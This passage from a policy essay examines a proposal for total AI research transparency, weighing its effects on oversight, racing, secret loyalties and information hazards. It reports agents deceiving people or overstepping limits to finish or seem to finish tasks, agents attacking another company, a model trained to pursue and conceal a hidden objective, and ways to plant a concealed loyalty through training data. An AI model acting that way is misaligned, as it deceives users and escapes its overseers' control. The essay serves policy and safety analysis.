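The AI Futures Project also expects more people to work on alignment. In 2026 most people with the relevant skills work outside the leading companies and cannot study their newest models. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says the reason for total research transparency is better safety research. A university group that bought computing time in an R&D datacenter could test an idea on the newest models instead of testing it on an older one and hoping the result carries over.

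I think this is the most convincing of the claimed benefits, because an alignment researcher can use the access without first persuading a government. How much it helps depends on what the research costs. The August investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, along with unusually high usage limits. Few university groups could pay that much for a single project.

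The claim about courts is more modest. Suppose a company complains that a regulator has punished it for political reasons, and the regulator replies that the company's experiments were dangerous. Today a judge would rely heavily on experts chosen by the two sides, and much of the evidence would be secret. If the experiments were public, independent experts could say whether the regulator had applied the same standard to other companies. Disclosure would therefore protect companies from bad regulators as well as protecting the public.

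Disclosure gives courts better evidence, but it does not make them faster or more independent. Judges can only enforce existing law, and they usually work more slowly than AI companies do. By the time a court ruled on a training run, the model might already be in use. In China, where courts answer to the Communist Party, they would be a weak check on a decision the leadership favoured.

### Whether anyone acts on what they learn

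Outside criticism sometimes gets results. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. This looks like the sequence the AI Futures Project has in mind, in which someone finds a weakness and the company responds. But these were changes to a document, so they don't show whether Anthropic would have delayed a model if METR had asked for more than a better explanation.

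OpenAI made larger changes after the Hugging Face breach. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes the changes it announced to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that it slowed frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. Disclosure probably added to the pressure, but OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, which would have been a strong reason to act even if METR had published nothing.

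The months before the breach are less encouraging, because a public warning that closely matched the danger did not prevent it. In May, METR reported that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. In July, OpenAI gave agents very hard tasks, some of them probably impossible, with unusually large budgets, and its monitoring missed what followed for a week. This one case cannot show that METR's warning had no effect, since OpenAI may have become more careful in other ways.

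Other industries offer better evidence, because governments there have required disclosure long enough to measure the effects. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. During that period, a federal rule began requiring suppliers to send their customers annual reports on water quality, including any violations. Among the larger suppliers that had to mail the reports, the researchers estimate that the rule cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Most households cannot switch to another water company, so the pressure presumably came from embarrassment or politics rather than lost sales.

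*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examined a law that made companies registered with the US financial regulator include their American mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the study could separate the effect of putting information in front of people from the effect of publishing it. Relative to mines whose owners the law did not cover, the affected mines had 11 percent fewer safety citations and 13 percent fewer injuries, while their labour productivity dropped by about 0.9 percent. If AI works the same way, one well-chosen figure that investors and officials cannot avoid seeing may do more good than a huge public archive.

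Both studies suggest that disclosure can change conduct, but frontier AI is a harder case. Water violations and mine injuries had agreed definitions, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model is to escaping control. The managers in these studies could also improve by doing familiar things more carefully, whereas an AI company that learns its model is deceptive may not know how to fix it.

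The AI Futures Project concedes that publication may discourage some useful work, a problem it calls "safety theater". A company that tests its model for deception and finds some has to publish the embarrassing result, which it could avoid by never running the test. Under filtered transparency, a smaller group of auditors and other companies would see the result, so the company would have less to fear. Wijk and colleagues felt a similar pressure in August. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

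Total research transparency would reduce the problem, since outsiders could run the embarrassing test themselves. Regulators could also require every company to run a standard set of tests, much as the law required the water suppliers to test their water. But Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling Out*, found that some Massachusetts suppliers took more samples than the rules required, which diluted the bad results and helped them avoid violations. An AI company could do much the same by running a required test many times under gentle conditions.

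Public argument also attracts people with interests to defend. A company that wants regulators to approve a method could pay for a dozen favourable analyses, and a rival could pay for a dozen alarming ones to slow it down. AI makes such analyses cheap to produce, and an overworked official might believe the side she already preferred. Today, though, the regulated company is often the only party with the data. Publication would probably make the debate noisier but less one-sided, and a neutral group could at least rerun a suspicious analysis. The AI Futures Project argues in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that anyone could also check regulators' reasons for banning a method.

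People who can check a decision may still be unable to change it. Kokotajlo admitted in *Training AGI in Secret* that even under his earlier, milder proposals, the same small group of biased people would make the important choices. The supplement to *AI 2040* on how the plan could fail includes scenarios in which the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies or approve safety cases because they underestimate the risk.

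In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model go on acquiring skills after its release. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits worldwide notice quickly. The method could be extremely valuable, but safety cases at that point depend on studying a model before release, and a model that keeps changing would undermine them. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban as long as it applies to both countries.

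In the scenario, disclosure does what its supporters promise up to the phone call, but after that the outcome depends on bargaining power. When a critic complained that the deal had no procedure for settling such disputes, the AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. It argued that public research with case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the status quo. That seems right to me, but it claims less than the argument that disclosure leads to good decisions. If Xi had refused, everyone would have understood the danger just as well, but the Americans would have had little left to bargain with except threats, such as destroying China's chips.

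## The argument that disclosure slows the race and spreads power

Governments would have fewer disputes like the one over continual learning if companies had less reason to look for dangerous methods. Today a company that finds a better algorithm can keep it secret and sell a better model than its rivals. If it had to publish the algorithm at once, its rivals could use it too, and the company would have paid for research that gave it no advantage. The AI Futures Project therefore expects publication to slow the race.

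It also expects publication to spread power. Laggards could use the leaders' methods, and outsiders could see whether a company had trained its models to secretly serve someone. These effects are plausible, but most depend at least as much on Plan A's other rules, especially the ceiling on capability, as on publication.

### The neuralese example

People and monitoring software can read the chains of thought of today's models. A model that reasoned in "neuralese" would pass long lists of numbers, rather than words, from one step of its thinking to the next. This might make it more capable, because a list of numbers can carry more information than a word, but nobody could read its reasoning. The AI Futures Project says many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, yet each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a rival develops it first.

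A two-company game with illustrative numbers shows how the incentives work. If only one company has a neuralese method, the method is worth 10 to that company, and the other company loses 10 in business. The research costs 2. Any company that uses the method also loses 3 because it can no longer monitor its own models well.

With audits only, inspectors see the research but rivals don't, and there is a 30 percent chance that regulators ban the method after the company has paid for the research. With full publication, the other company can copy the method immediately and for free. The table gives Company A's average payoff.

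| Regime | Only A researches it | Both research it | Only the rival researches it | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | +5 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| Audits only | +2.9 | −4.1 | −7 | 0 |
| Full publication | −5 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

Under secrecy, A does better by researching neuralese, whether or not its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up at −5 when they could have had 0. Audits reduce the stakes but don't change the decision. With these numbers, the companies hold back only if they think a ban is more than about 71 percent likely. A company that has already started has a reason to persuade the government that neuralese is less dangerous than it sounds.

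Under full publication, A does better by not doing the research, no matter what its rival does. It doesn't need to do the research as a precaution, because it would see any serious attempt by the rival and could copy the result.

The −3 in the bottom row is a problem, though. A copies the method even though this makes its models harder to monitor, because otherwise it would lose customers to the company that uses it. Publication removes the reason to discover neuralese first, but someone might discover it anyway, such as a university group that wants recognition more than profit. Every company would then have the method and a commercial reason to use it. Plan A would therefore still need a ban on using neuralese, and publication would help mainly by letting everyone check that the others were obeying it.

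Companies may also be more restrained than the table assumes. The four companies in METR's May report all said that their models did not use neuralese architectures, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence essay by the METR staff member who ran that exercise. That may be because neuralese doesn't work well enough yet, and the companies' answers don't rule out research on it. The essay adds that several companies have accidentally trained on their models' chains of thought. Many developers try to limit this because it can teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. Publishing the training code could help even if it didn't change incentives, since an outsider might notice the mistake.

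### What companies would still compete for

The AI Futures Project calls algorithms the companies' main "moat", or protection against competitors. If other advantages are equally important, much of the race would continue even if the companies published their algorithms.

Computing power is the most obvious advantage that publishing research would not equalize. Planned Obsolescence counts it as another big part of the American lead over China. Krier cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, to argue that algorithmic improvements have mattered relatively less since companies began scaling up computing faster around 2018. If two companies have the same code but one has ten times as many chips, it can finish the other's three-month training run in nine days. That company would gain a lot from seeing everyone else's ideas. Plan A deals with this by limiting computing power and capability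 directly, which publication cannot do.

Companies could also compete on data, because Plan A leaves many datasets secret. If the group is right that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak, about a third would stay private, and companies would have good reason to shift their spending to that third. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks data could plausibly replace computing as the main bottleneck by 2028–2030, and points to the fast-growing revenue of companies such as Mercor, which supplies experts to produce training data. Another commenter expects companies to favour research useful only with their own data or hardware. For example, a company might publish its method for training a medical model but keep secret the 50,000 expert-written cases that make the method work.

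Companies would also keep competing for staff and customers, though not all of this competition is dangerous. If a hospital has built its records system around one company's model, a rival might try to win the hospital over with better support or a lower price, which does little to bring superintelligence closer. Competition over chips and data does more, because chips and data directly affect what the models can do.

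Even a short lead might justify developing a new method. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post argues that the group overstates how much publication would discourage research, because it neglects the advantage of moving first. Suppose the 10 in the table comes in evenly over a year. A company would then need a six-month lead to recover neuralese's total cost of 5, but only about ten weeks for a method that cost 2 to develop and did not harm monitoring. Since the logs would be public almost immediately, rivals could start copying as soon as early experiments looked promising. This would make long leads rare, but a company that had already reserved the computing power for a large run might still get a ten-week lead.

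Researchers also have their own reasons to make discoveries. Nevin Freeman, a podcast host, suggested to Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, that publication might attract researchers by bringing academic publishing back to well-funded companies. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, Dean found this compelling and said that regulation had to be the main way to slow algorithmic progress. This account is second-hand, but it fits the plan, in which regulators limit algorithmic progress directly and the group describes the change in incentives as a second layer of defence.

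Another commenter thinks publication would speed up progress, because most advances in AI came from people giving knowledge away. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built. If publication halved spending on new algorithms but doubled what each dollar achieved by letting researchers build on everyone's results, the pace would not change. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The claim that publication makes racing for a particular method less profitable is therefore much safer than the claim that it slows the whole field.

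### Fewer new methods as a goal

Krier objects that compulsory disclosure would damage the incentive to find whatever algorithmic innovations remain, and that it would weaken property rights, which he considers a bad idea commercially. In most industries this would be a serious objection. Patents also require inventors to publish, but they grant years of exclusive use in return, and total research transparency offers nothing comparable.

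In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agrees that publication would "neuter commercial incentives" to develop new algorithms, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". Its reasons, which also explain the plan's preference for larger training runs, are that nobody can take back an algorithm and that algorithms are hard to keep from covert projects. The group also accepts that its policies would dramatically cut AI companies' profits in the short run, compared with a race.

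So the two sides mostly agree about the effect of disclosure and disagree about whether it is bad. The Epoch work Krier cites somewhat weakens his own objection, because if algorithms matter less than they used to, discouraging work on them does less harm. It also weakens the AI Futures Project's case, because publication would then remove less of the reason to race.

If the group is wrong about the danger, Plan A could do a lot of harm. Suppose better methods would normally halve the computing needed for a given task every year, and Plan A slowed this to once every two years. After five years, the task would need about a sixth of the original computing instead of a thirty-second. At the same chip prices, it would cost between five and six times as much as it would have without the slowdown. A rural clinic that could have afforded an AI to read its scans might have to wait several more years,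 and some patients would die because of the delay.

The plan would also hold back the most capable systems, along with any advances they might have brought in medicine or energy. People would still gain a great deal from expert-level AI, which the group expects to spread quickly enough without a race. But to anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant or fairly harmless, the plan would give up real benefits to avoid an imaginary catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is likely to come soon, says people who disagree should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

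Some of the lost methods might have made AI safer, because publication alone discourages useful research as well as dangerous research. A company has a commercial incentive to look for a network design that is both cheaper to train and easier to interpret, and publication would weaken that incentive. The AI Futures Project, replying to a commenter who raised the problem that markets undersupply public goods, said that some algorithmic progress would continue and that solving alignment without any such progress was probably impossible. A government could pay for safety methods that companies no longer wanted to fund, but someone would have to choose which ones.

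### Whether laggards would catch up

The AI Futures Project expects power to come increasingly from control of the best AIs. Hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot today, but the company that runs it decides what it refuses to do and could change its behaviour in a crisis. If dozens of companies in different countries had equally good models, customers could leave one that served them badly. If a government used its country's AIs for propaganda, citizens might be able to get the truth from a foreign model. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak praised the plan's push for more transparency and diffusion, though in less specific terms.

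The group thinks publication would make a slowdown easier to agree on, and laggards would gain from both the slowdown and the published methods. To illustrate how much each might contribute with hypothetical numbers, suppose that reaching the ceiling on capability takes 100 units of computing with the best methods. A laggard has 20 units and methods half as efficient, so it is effectively a tenth of the way there.

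If the laggard's computing doubles every year, it reaches the ceiling in about 3.3 years, or 2.3 years if the leaders publish their methods and it can use them. Without a ceiling, if the leader's computing also doubled every year, the laggard would stay at a fifth of the leader's level even if it used every published algorithm. So the ceiling lets the laggard catch up, and publication speeds this up.

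Publication could even hurt some small companies. Today, a startup with a clever idea and few chips can keep the idea secret while it raises money. Under Plan A, a company with a hundred times its computing power could read the idea and use it first. An established laggard with plenty of chips, such as a large Chinese or European company, would benefit much more than a startup.

Krier doubts that a ceiling would help AI spread, and compares the claim to calling rent control a housing-supply policy. He says a government that wants diffusion should encourage companies to develop and adopt AI products. But he is mainly concerned with how many people use AI, whereas this part of Plan A is about how many organisations can build the best models. A country could have AI in every school and hospital and still get all of it from one company, and Krier's policy would do little to change that. The AI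 Futures Project's policy, however, might do little to get more people using AI.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if its developer has trained it to serve some person or group without telling its users. It might behave normally for years and then act on that loyalty when the stakes are high. For example, a ministry might use an AI to draft regulations, and the AI might quietly weaken any clause that would hurt its developer's owner. An ordinary test would probably miss this, because the tester would have to ask about the right clause and know what an honest draft looks like.

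The AI Futures Project argues that total research transparency "basically kills this threat", because monitors would track and publish every step of training. An engineer who wanted to create the loyalty might ask an AI assistant to write 10,000 examples in which a model protects the owner's interests, then change the training code to reward that behaviour. Outside readers could see both her request and the code. Under filtered transparency, American auditors might overlook a political bias because they were busy or shared it, and Chinese auditors might not care, whereas publication would let anyone who did care look for it.

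A careful engineer could hide a loyalty much better, however. She could have someone write the examples outside the monitored campus, bring them in under a dull name such as "style corrections", and leave the code unchanged. The public would see that the company had trained on a dataset with that name, but the examples could go into the opaque database, which only AIs can read. The record of what entered the campus might not help either, if the withheld datasets were exempt from it or arrived encrypted. Keeping data secret therefore leaves a large gap in transparency, because training data is where someone could most easily hide a loyalty.

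An experiment at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The model tried to give the answers it believed the scoring systems used in training would favour, even when this made the answers worse, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit the goal. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only put questions to the model and did not find the goal.

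With only four teams, this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so it is unclear from their results alone which mattered more. But the public would have neither in full under Plan A. Outside auditors could read the code and run experiments on checkpoints, which would leave them better off than the fourth team but worse off than the other three. The training record would make secret loyalties harder to create and riskier to attempt, as Planned Obsolescence also argues. It would not make them impossible, so the group's claim is too strong.

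A developer can also change a model's behaviour without training it. The AI Futures Project says xAI and Google appear to have put hidden agendas into their models blatantly enough for people to notice. In the best-known xAI case, in May 2025, its chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions Grok received before each conversation, which a complete record of its training would not have shown. Catching such cases would require companies to publish those instructions too and prove that they were the ones in use.

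### Many developers of nearly equal strength

Several commenters worry that Plan A would create many frontier developers. One, in a reply to the AI Futures Project's post, thinks two frontier companies are much easier to control than a dozen on three continents, and considers Anthropic an unusually responsible leader. Spreading power more widely protects people against a tyrant, but it also increases the number of developers that could cause a disaster. If each developer had a 1 percent chance a year of doing something disastrous, the yearly chance of at least one doing so would be about 2 percent with two developers and about 26 percent with thirty.

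Coordination would also be slower than with only two developers, when a single phone call might settle a dispute. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post imagines that India's leading company publishes a paper on a new training dataset, but the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the work fully. The American regulator has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about models from several countries. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, the Europeans and two American companies have probably copied something similar, and nobody thinks the matter is worth a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way.

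While the deal holds, the ceiling and the monitored campuses make thirty companies less dangerous than they would be in an open race. If the deal collapsed, all thirty would know the best methods. The plan is to destroy the data centres first, but this would have to work at more sites and with more governments involved.

The developers also might not stay nearly equal. One reviewer who largely endorses the plan's advice is only about 70 percent confident that it would produce a world with many comparable AIs, and thinks a better plan may be needed to get there. Planned Obsolescence describes how a small lead can quickly become overwhelming if AI improves itself fast enough. The ceiling prevents this until 2040, when the careful advance to superintelligence begins. A company with slightly more chips or better private data could then pull away from the others. Publication would let its rivals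 see this happening, but stopping it would require limiting how fast the company advances.

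## Information hazards: what published research gives to others

Companies that used published methods to catch up would at least be inspected, but the same publications would also reach people nobody inspects, including some the deal is meant to stop.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that true information will cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spreads. He distinguished several forms. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because an attacker needs the details themselves. An idea hazard can do harm without the details. For example, once physicists knew that splitting atoms could power a bomb, they could work out much of the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out one item among many and so shows an attacker where to look.

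Plan A deals best with data hazards, since the weights and many datasets stay on the campus. Ideas would still leave the campus, and outsiders could see from the live record of experiments which ones were working. If three companies moved most of their computing to the same new method in one month, a hidden laboratory could infer that the method worked before anyone published a paper. A commenter on Kokotajlo's earlier essay against secrecy had this worry even about the essay's milder measures, and thought that announcing new capabilities would point rivals towards the right research and help them raise money for it.

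In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term. Over the longer term, he thought openness about safety methods and developers' goals was probably good, but he worried about openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities. Sharing these may leave the leading developers very close together when advanced AI arrives, with little time for safety work. A developer two weeks ahead of its rivals would lose its lead if it paused for a month to work on safety.

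Plan A would publish the kinds of research that worried Bostrom as well as the kinds he favoured. A possible defence is that the close race he described cannot happen while two governments hold every developer under the same ceiling. But a covert project would ignore the ceiling, and the ceiling would disappear if the deal collapsed.

People outside the deal would want different things from the public record. A government with hidden chips would want training methods that get more out of them. A small group with few chips could build a dangerous system only if someone published a method that needed so little computing power. Someone planning a biological or cyber attack might have no interest in building AI and would instead search the experiments and transcripts for dangerous findings.

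### What a covert project would learn

The AI Futures Project roughly guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency. It guesses that 47 percent would leak under filtered transparency, in which researchers work inside a secured site that releases only approved reports, and 14 percent under algorithmic security, in which the researchers also cannot leave. The group says its members are not security experts and invites experts to make better estimates.

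The 67 percent figure depends on how much progress a reader could copy. A few pages are enough to describe a new network architecture or a better optimizer, the procedure for adjusting the weights during training. A covert project could start testing either one the day its staff read the description.

Other kinds of progress are hard to copy even when nobody hides them. Companies train models on huge libraries of reinforcement learning tasks, and a covert project that reads about a library of 50,000 tasks still has to build its own or steal the files. Engineers design some software for one kind of chip, and some methods help only in very large training runs, so a project with different or fewer chips gains little from them. Under the plan, regulators would steer companies towards progress of this kind. But that would make the plan's other aims harder to achieve, because a private dataset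 that outsiders cannot copy is also hard for them to check.

Under the narrower regimes, the main problem is that people can memorise information. The authors expect most leaks under filtered transparency to come from researchers who go home and tell their governments what they saw. Someone could also hide a message in an approved report. Keeping the researchers on site would stop most of this, but the authors still consider it "incredibly difficult" to protect algorithms from the most capable states.

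By these estimates, publication adds about 20 percentage points to what would leak under filtered transparency. The authors accept the extra leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

The averages don't account for timing or distinguish between readers. A published method reaches a covert project at once, while a spy's report might arrive a year late or contain mistakes. Timing is among the things the authors would like security experts to forecast. A major intelligence service might learn many of a company's methods even without publication. Kokotajlo pointed out in his essay against secrecy that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A group of twenty people has no intelligence service, so publication could raise its share from almost nothing to 67 percent.

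### How slower discovery limits the leak

To illustrate what these shares could mean, suppose that research at the monitored sites lets one chip do the work of 100. Such improvements multiply, so this calculation treats each percentage as a share of logarithmic progress. If the research consists of two tenfold improvements and a covert project learns one of them, the project has half of the progress and a tenfold gain. More generally, a project that learns a share *s* of a *G*-fold improvement gains a factor of *G* to the power *s*.

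| Regime | Share that leaks | Covert project's gain from 100-fold progress | Gain from 10-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 22 times | 4.7 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 8.7 times | 3.0 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |

If progress is 100-fold under both regimes, the covert project gains two and a half times as much under total research transparency as under filtered transparency. But if total transparency, together with the plan's limits on new methods, cuts progress to 10-fold, the covert project gains only 4.7-fold, less than under filtered transparency with research at full speed. The covert project's gains are equal under the two regimes if total transparency holds progress to about 25-fold.

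Algorithmic security is much harder to match, because total research transparency would have to hold progress to about 2.6-fold while the sealed sites achieved 100-fold. But the 14 percent figure may be misleading. If it means a one-in-seven chance that a single defector takes everything, the covert project usually gains nothing but occasionally gains the full 100-fold.

This is why the main proposed protection against leaks is to prevent new algorithms from being developed. If discovery does not slow, the covert project gets the 22-fold improvement. If researchers work faster because they can build on everyone's results, and progress reaches 200-fold, the covert project gets a 35-fold improvement. Regulators who try to slow discovery may also act too late, because outsiders will already have read the early results of any work that causes a dispute like the one over continual learning.

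Slower discovery also reduces the inspected projects' advantage in methods. In the example, their methods are 4.6 times as effective as the covert project's after 100-fold progress, but only 2.1 times as effective after 10-fold progress. This would matter if the world needed its own AIs to defend itself against the covert one, though Plan A relies mostly on a large advantage in chips.

Inspectors would miss some chips, though Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing ones. The covert project in one branch of the scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research and development, so the project has about one two-hundredth of the world's research computing. With a 22-fold gain, its chips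 would do the work of 11 million, only about a ninth of the 2029 research total. Leaked methods alone would not bring it to that total until public research had made computing about 2,700 times as effective, though its own discoveries would get it there sooner.

One reader was baffled by the scenario's dates for this branch. When the deal takes full effect, an open race would reach superintelligence in only about a year, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044, even though it can read nearly all the new algorithms. A co-author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has far less of it. That answer is reasonable as long as progress continues to require a lot of chips.

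### What secrecy achieves today

Leading companies already keep most of their methods and weights secret, so the speed at which others catch up gives some idea of how much secrecy delays them. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

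The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results to account for uncertainty. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If they had required its main estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag also varies by skill and was about seven months in a test on photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

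The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Tests may also overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

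Epoch's data also give a hint of how much computing a latecomer can save. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing to train, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Possible explanations for the difference include better methods and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

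If rivals catch up within months anyway, publishing methods gives away less than it seems to. But this evidence comes from companies with many chips and skilled engineers, so it is a weak guide to a small group that has neither.

The short lag is also a problem for Plan A's distinction between methods and weights. When the halt begins, anyone may be able to download models perhaps half a year behind the frontier, and no later ban could recall those copies. A commenter on the launch post worried that newly published techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. A group that improved such a model would avoid the cost of training one from scratch, and that cost is supposed to make publishing methods safer than publishing weights.

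### A discovery that needs few chips

Plan A's advantage in chips would be much less reassuring if someone found a way to build superintelligence with few of them. Another commenter thinks researchers will probably find such a way if they can keep communicating freely. The Consortium's rules mostly limit what people do with large data centres, so a university researcher could test a new learning method on a small model, find that it learned far more efficiently than today's networks, and post the method online.

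The commenter quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks progress towards AGI depends on people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that once someone develops the new paradigm, tens of thousands of actors around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

Plan A could make such a discovery more dangerous, because it lets chips accumulate while holding back algorithms. A breakthrough in 2034 would have far more hardware to run on than the same breakthrough in 2027. One reader argued that an efficient algorithm would still need a large model and a lot of computing power, then withdrew the argument after noticing that the plan shifts progress towards hardware.

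The authors accept that a new paradigm would go straight to any covert projects and that "there's no way to undo that". Another commenter concluded that people this unsure which policy is right should prefer one they can change later, which counts against publication.

The commenter who quoted Byrnes wants to stop the knowledge from spreading. Only researchers with security clearances would have access to advanced AI methods, and passing those methods on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither government feared it was falling behind. The commenter would prefer to dissolve the laboratories, but thinks any restriction on sharing discoveries would help.

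American restrictions on radar and nuclear weapons research show that governments can limit the spread of technical knowledge for decades. Those restrictions covered military work, much of which the government funded. But universities worldwide teach machine learning, and people in countries outside the deal could publish whatever they liked.

One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would have some benefits but would probably damage public understanding of AI risks and safety cases. For example, officials might classify a learning method because it was too powerful, and a company might then write a safety case for a model that used it. An outside expert who could have found a mistake in that safety case might never learn that the method existed. The author also mentioned the usual reasons against restricting speech, but was open to restrictions if the political will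 appeared and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that anyone still unconvinced of the danger has already failed to learn from the available evidence, so more evidence would change few minds. The case for disclosure assumes that more evidence would help persuade at least regulators, who have to judge particular methods as well as AI in general.

Secrecy would also do little to restrain the two governments themselves. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese inspectors all knew of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret without the other finding out. The deal would then last only if both were too afraid of the algorithm to use it. The advocate of restrictions replied that the main benefit of restrictions was delay, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent even if only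 the two governments had the algorithm.

A halt would not remove the problem either, because Plan S, as described, bans only AI research that needs a lot of computing. Small experiments could continue, and their results would spread. Limiting the supply of chips would help more directly, because a newly published method would have less hardware to run on. One commenter favours a version of Plan A that tightly restricts chips but lets algorithms improve, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

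Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter who agrees with the paper that it is unlikely believes that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. But companies with large data centres have had good reason to look for methods that suit them, so past progress is weak evidence of whether a different approach could work with much less computing. If such a method is within reach, total research transparency is only a small part of the problem, because academics already publish their work without being required to. A government that wanted to keep the method from spreading would have to restrict universities as well as AI companies, and if no such method exists, it would have given up open research for nothing.

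### Findings useful for an attack

Published AI research could also help someone who never trains a model. Besides weights and data, Plan A lets companies withhold a small amount of other sensitive information, but this exception would have to cover a lot. When a company tests its model and finds that it can help with biological weapons, the transcript may contain the help the testers were worried about. The transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face may include techniques that would work against other companies. Anyone could request these files unless the exception covered them.

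Public access to the campus creates another risk, because a customer could retrain a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. The altered weights would stay on the campus, but the customer could take the answers away, and everyone else could read them in the public database. The proposal does not describe how the campus would screen its customers.

In an earlier essay, Kokotajlo suggested that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to their internal models. When a commenter asked about misuse, a defender of the idea replied that monitoring and the limited number of users would greatly reduce it, and that biology was the main remaining worry. Plan A would keep the monitoring but open the campus to anyone who could pay.

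Software flaws and dangerous pathogens need different publication rules. Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes the details weeks or months later, once users can install a fix. Immediate publication would leave no time to prepare the fix, but a short delay would solve most of the problem. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software updates, so a dangerous biological finding could remain dangerous for years.

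Biologists faced this problem in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely passed from person to person. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

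This compromise required giving the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, but the American government found no practical way to do so. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the biosecurity board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

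The dispute partly supports the AI Futures Project's doubts about keeping knowledge within a chosen group. No known attack has used the papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because such attacks are rare and someone could still use the information decades from now. The board also had months to think before the papers appeared, whereas under Plan A anyone could request a similar result as soon as it was in the database.

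The American government later put more emphasis on reviewing research before it was done. In March 2012, it told its agencies to review current and proposed projects on certain dangerous pathogens, and in 2014 it paused funding for some experiments of this kind. Plan A also tries to prevent dangerous discoveries rather than hide them, but its Consortium countries discuss whether to ban research only after seeing one another's work, and by then a covert project may have read the same results. Companies could instead submit risky experiments to regulators before starting them. Those proposals would have to stay confidential until regulators had decided, because publishing a proposal would give away the idea.

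## Enforceability: checking that the disclosure is complete

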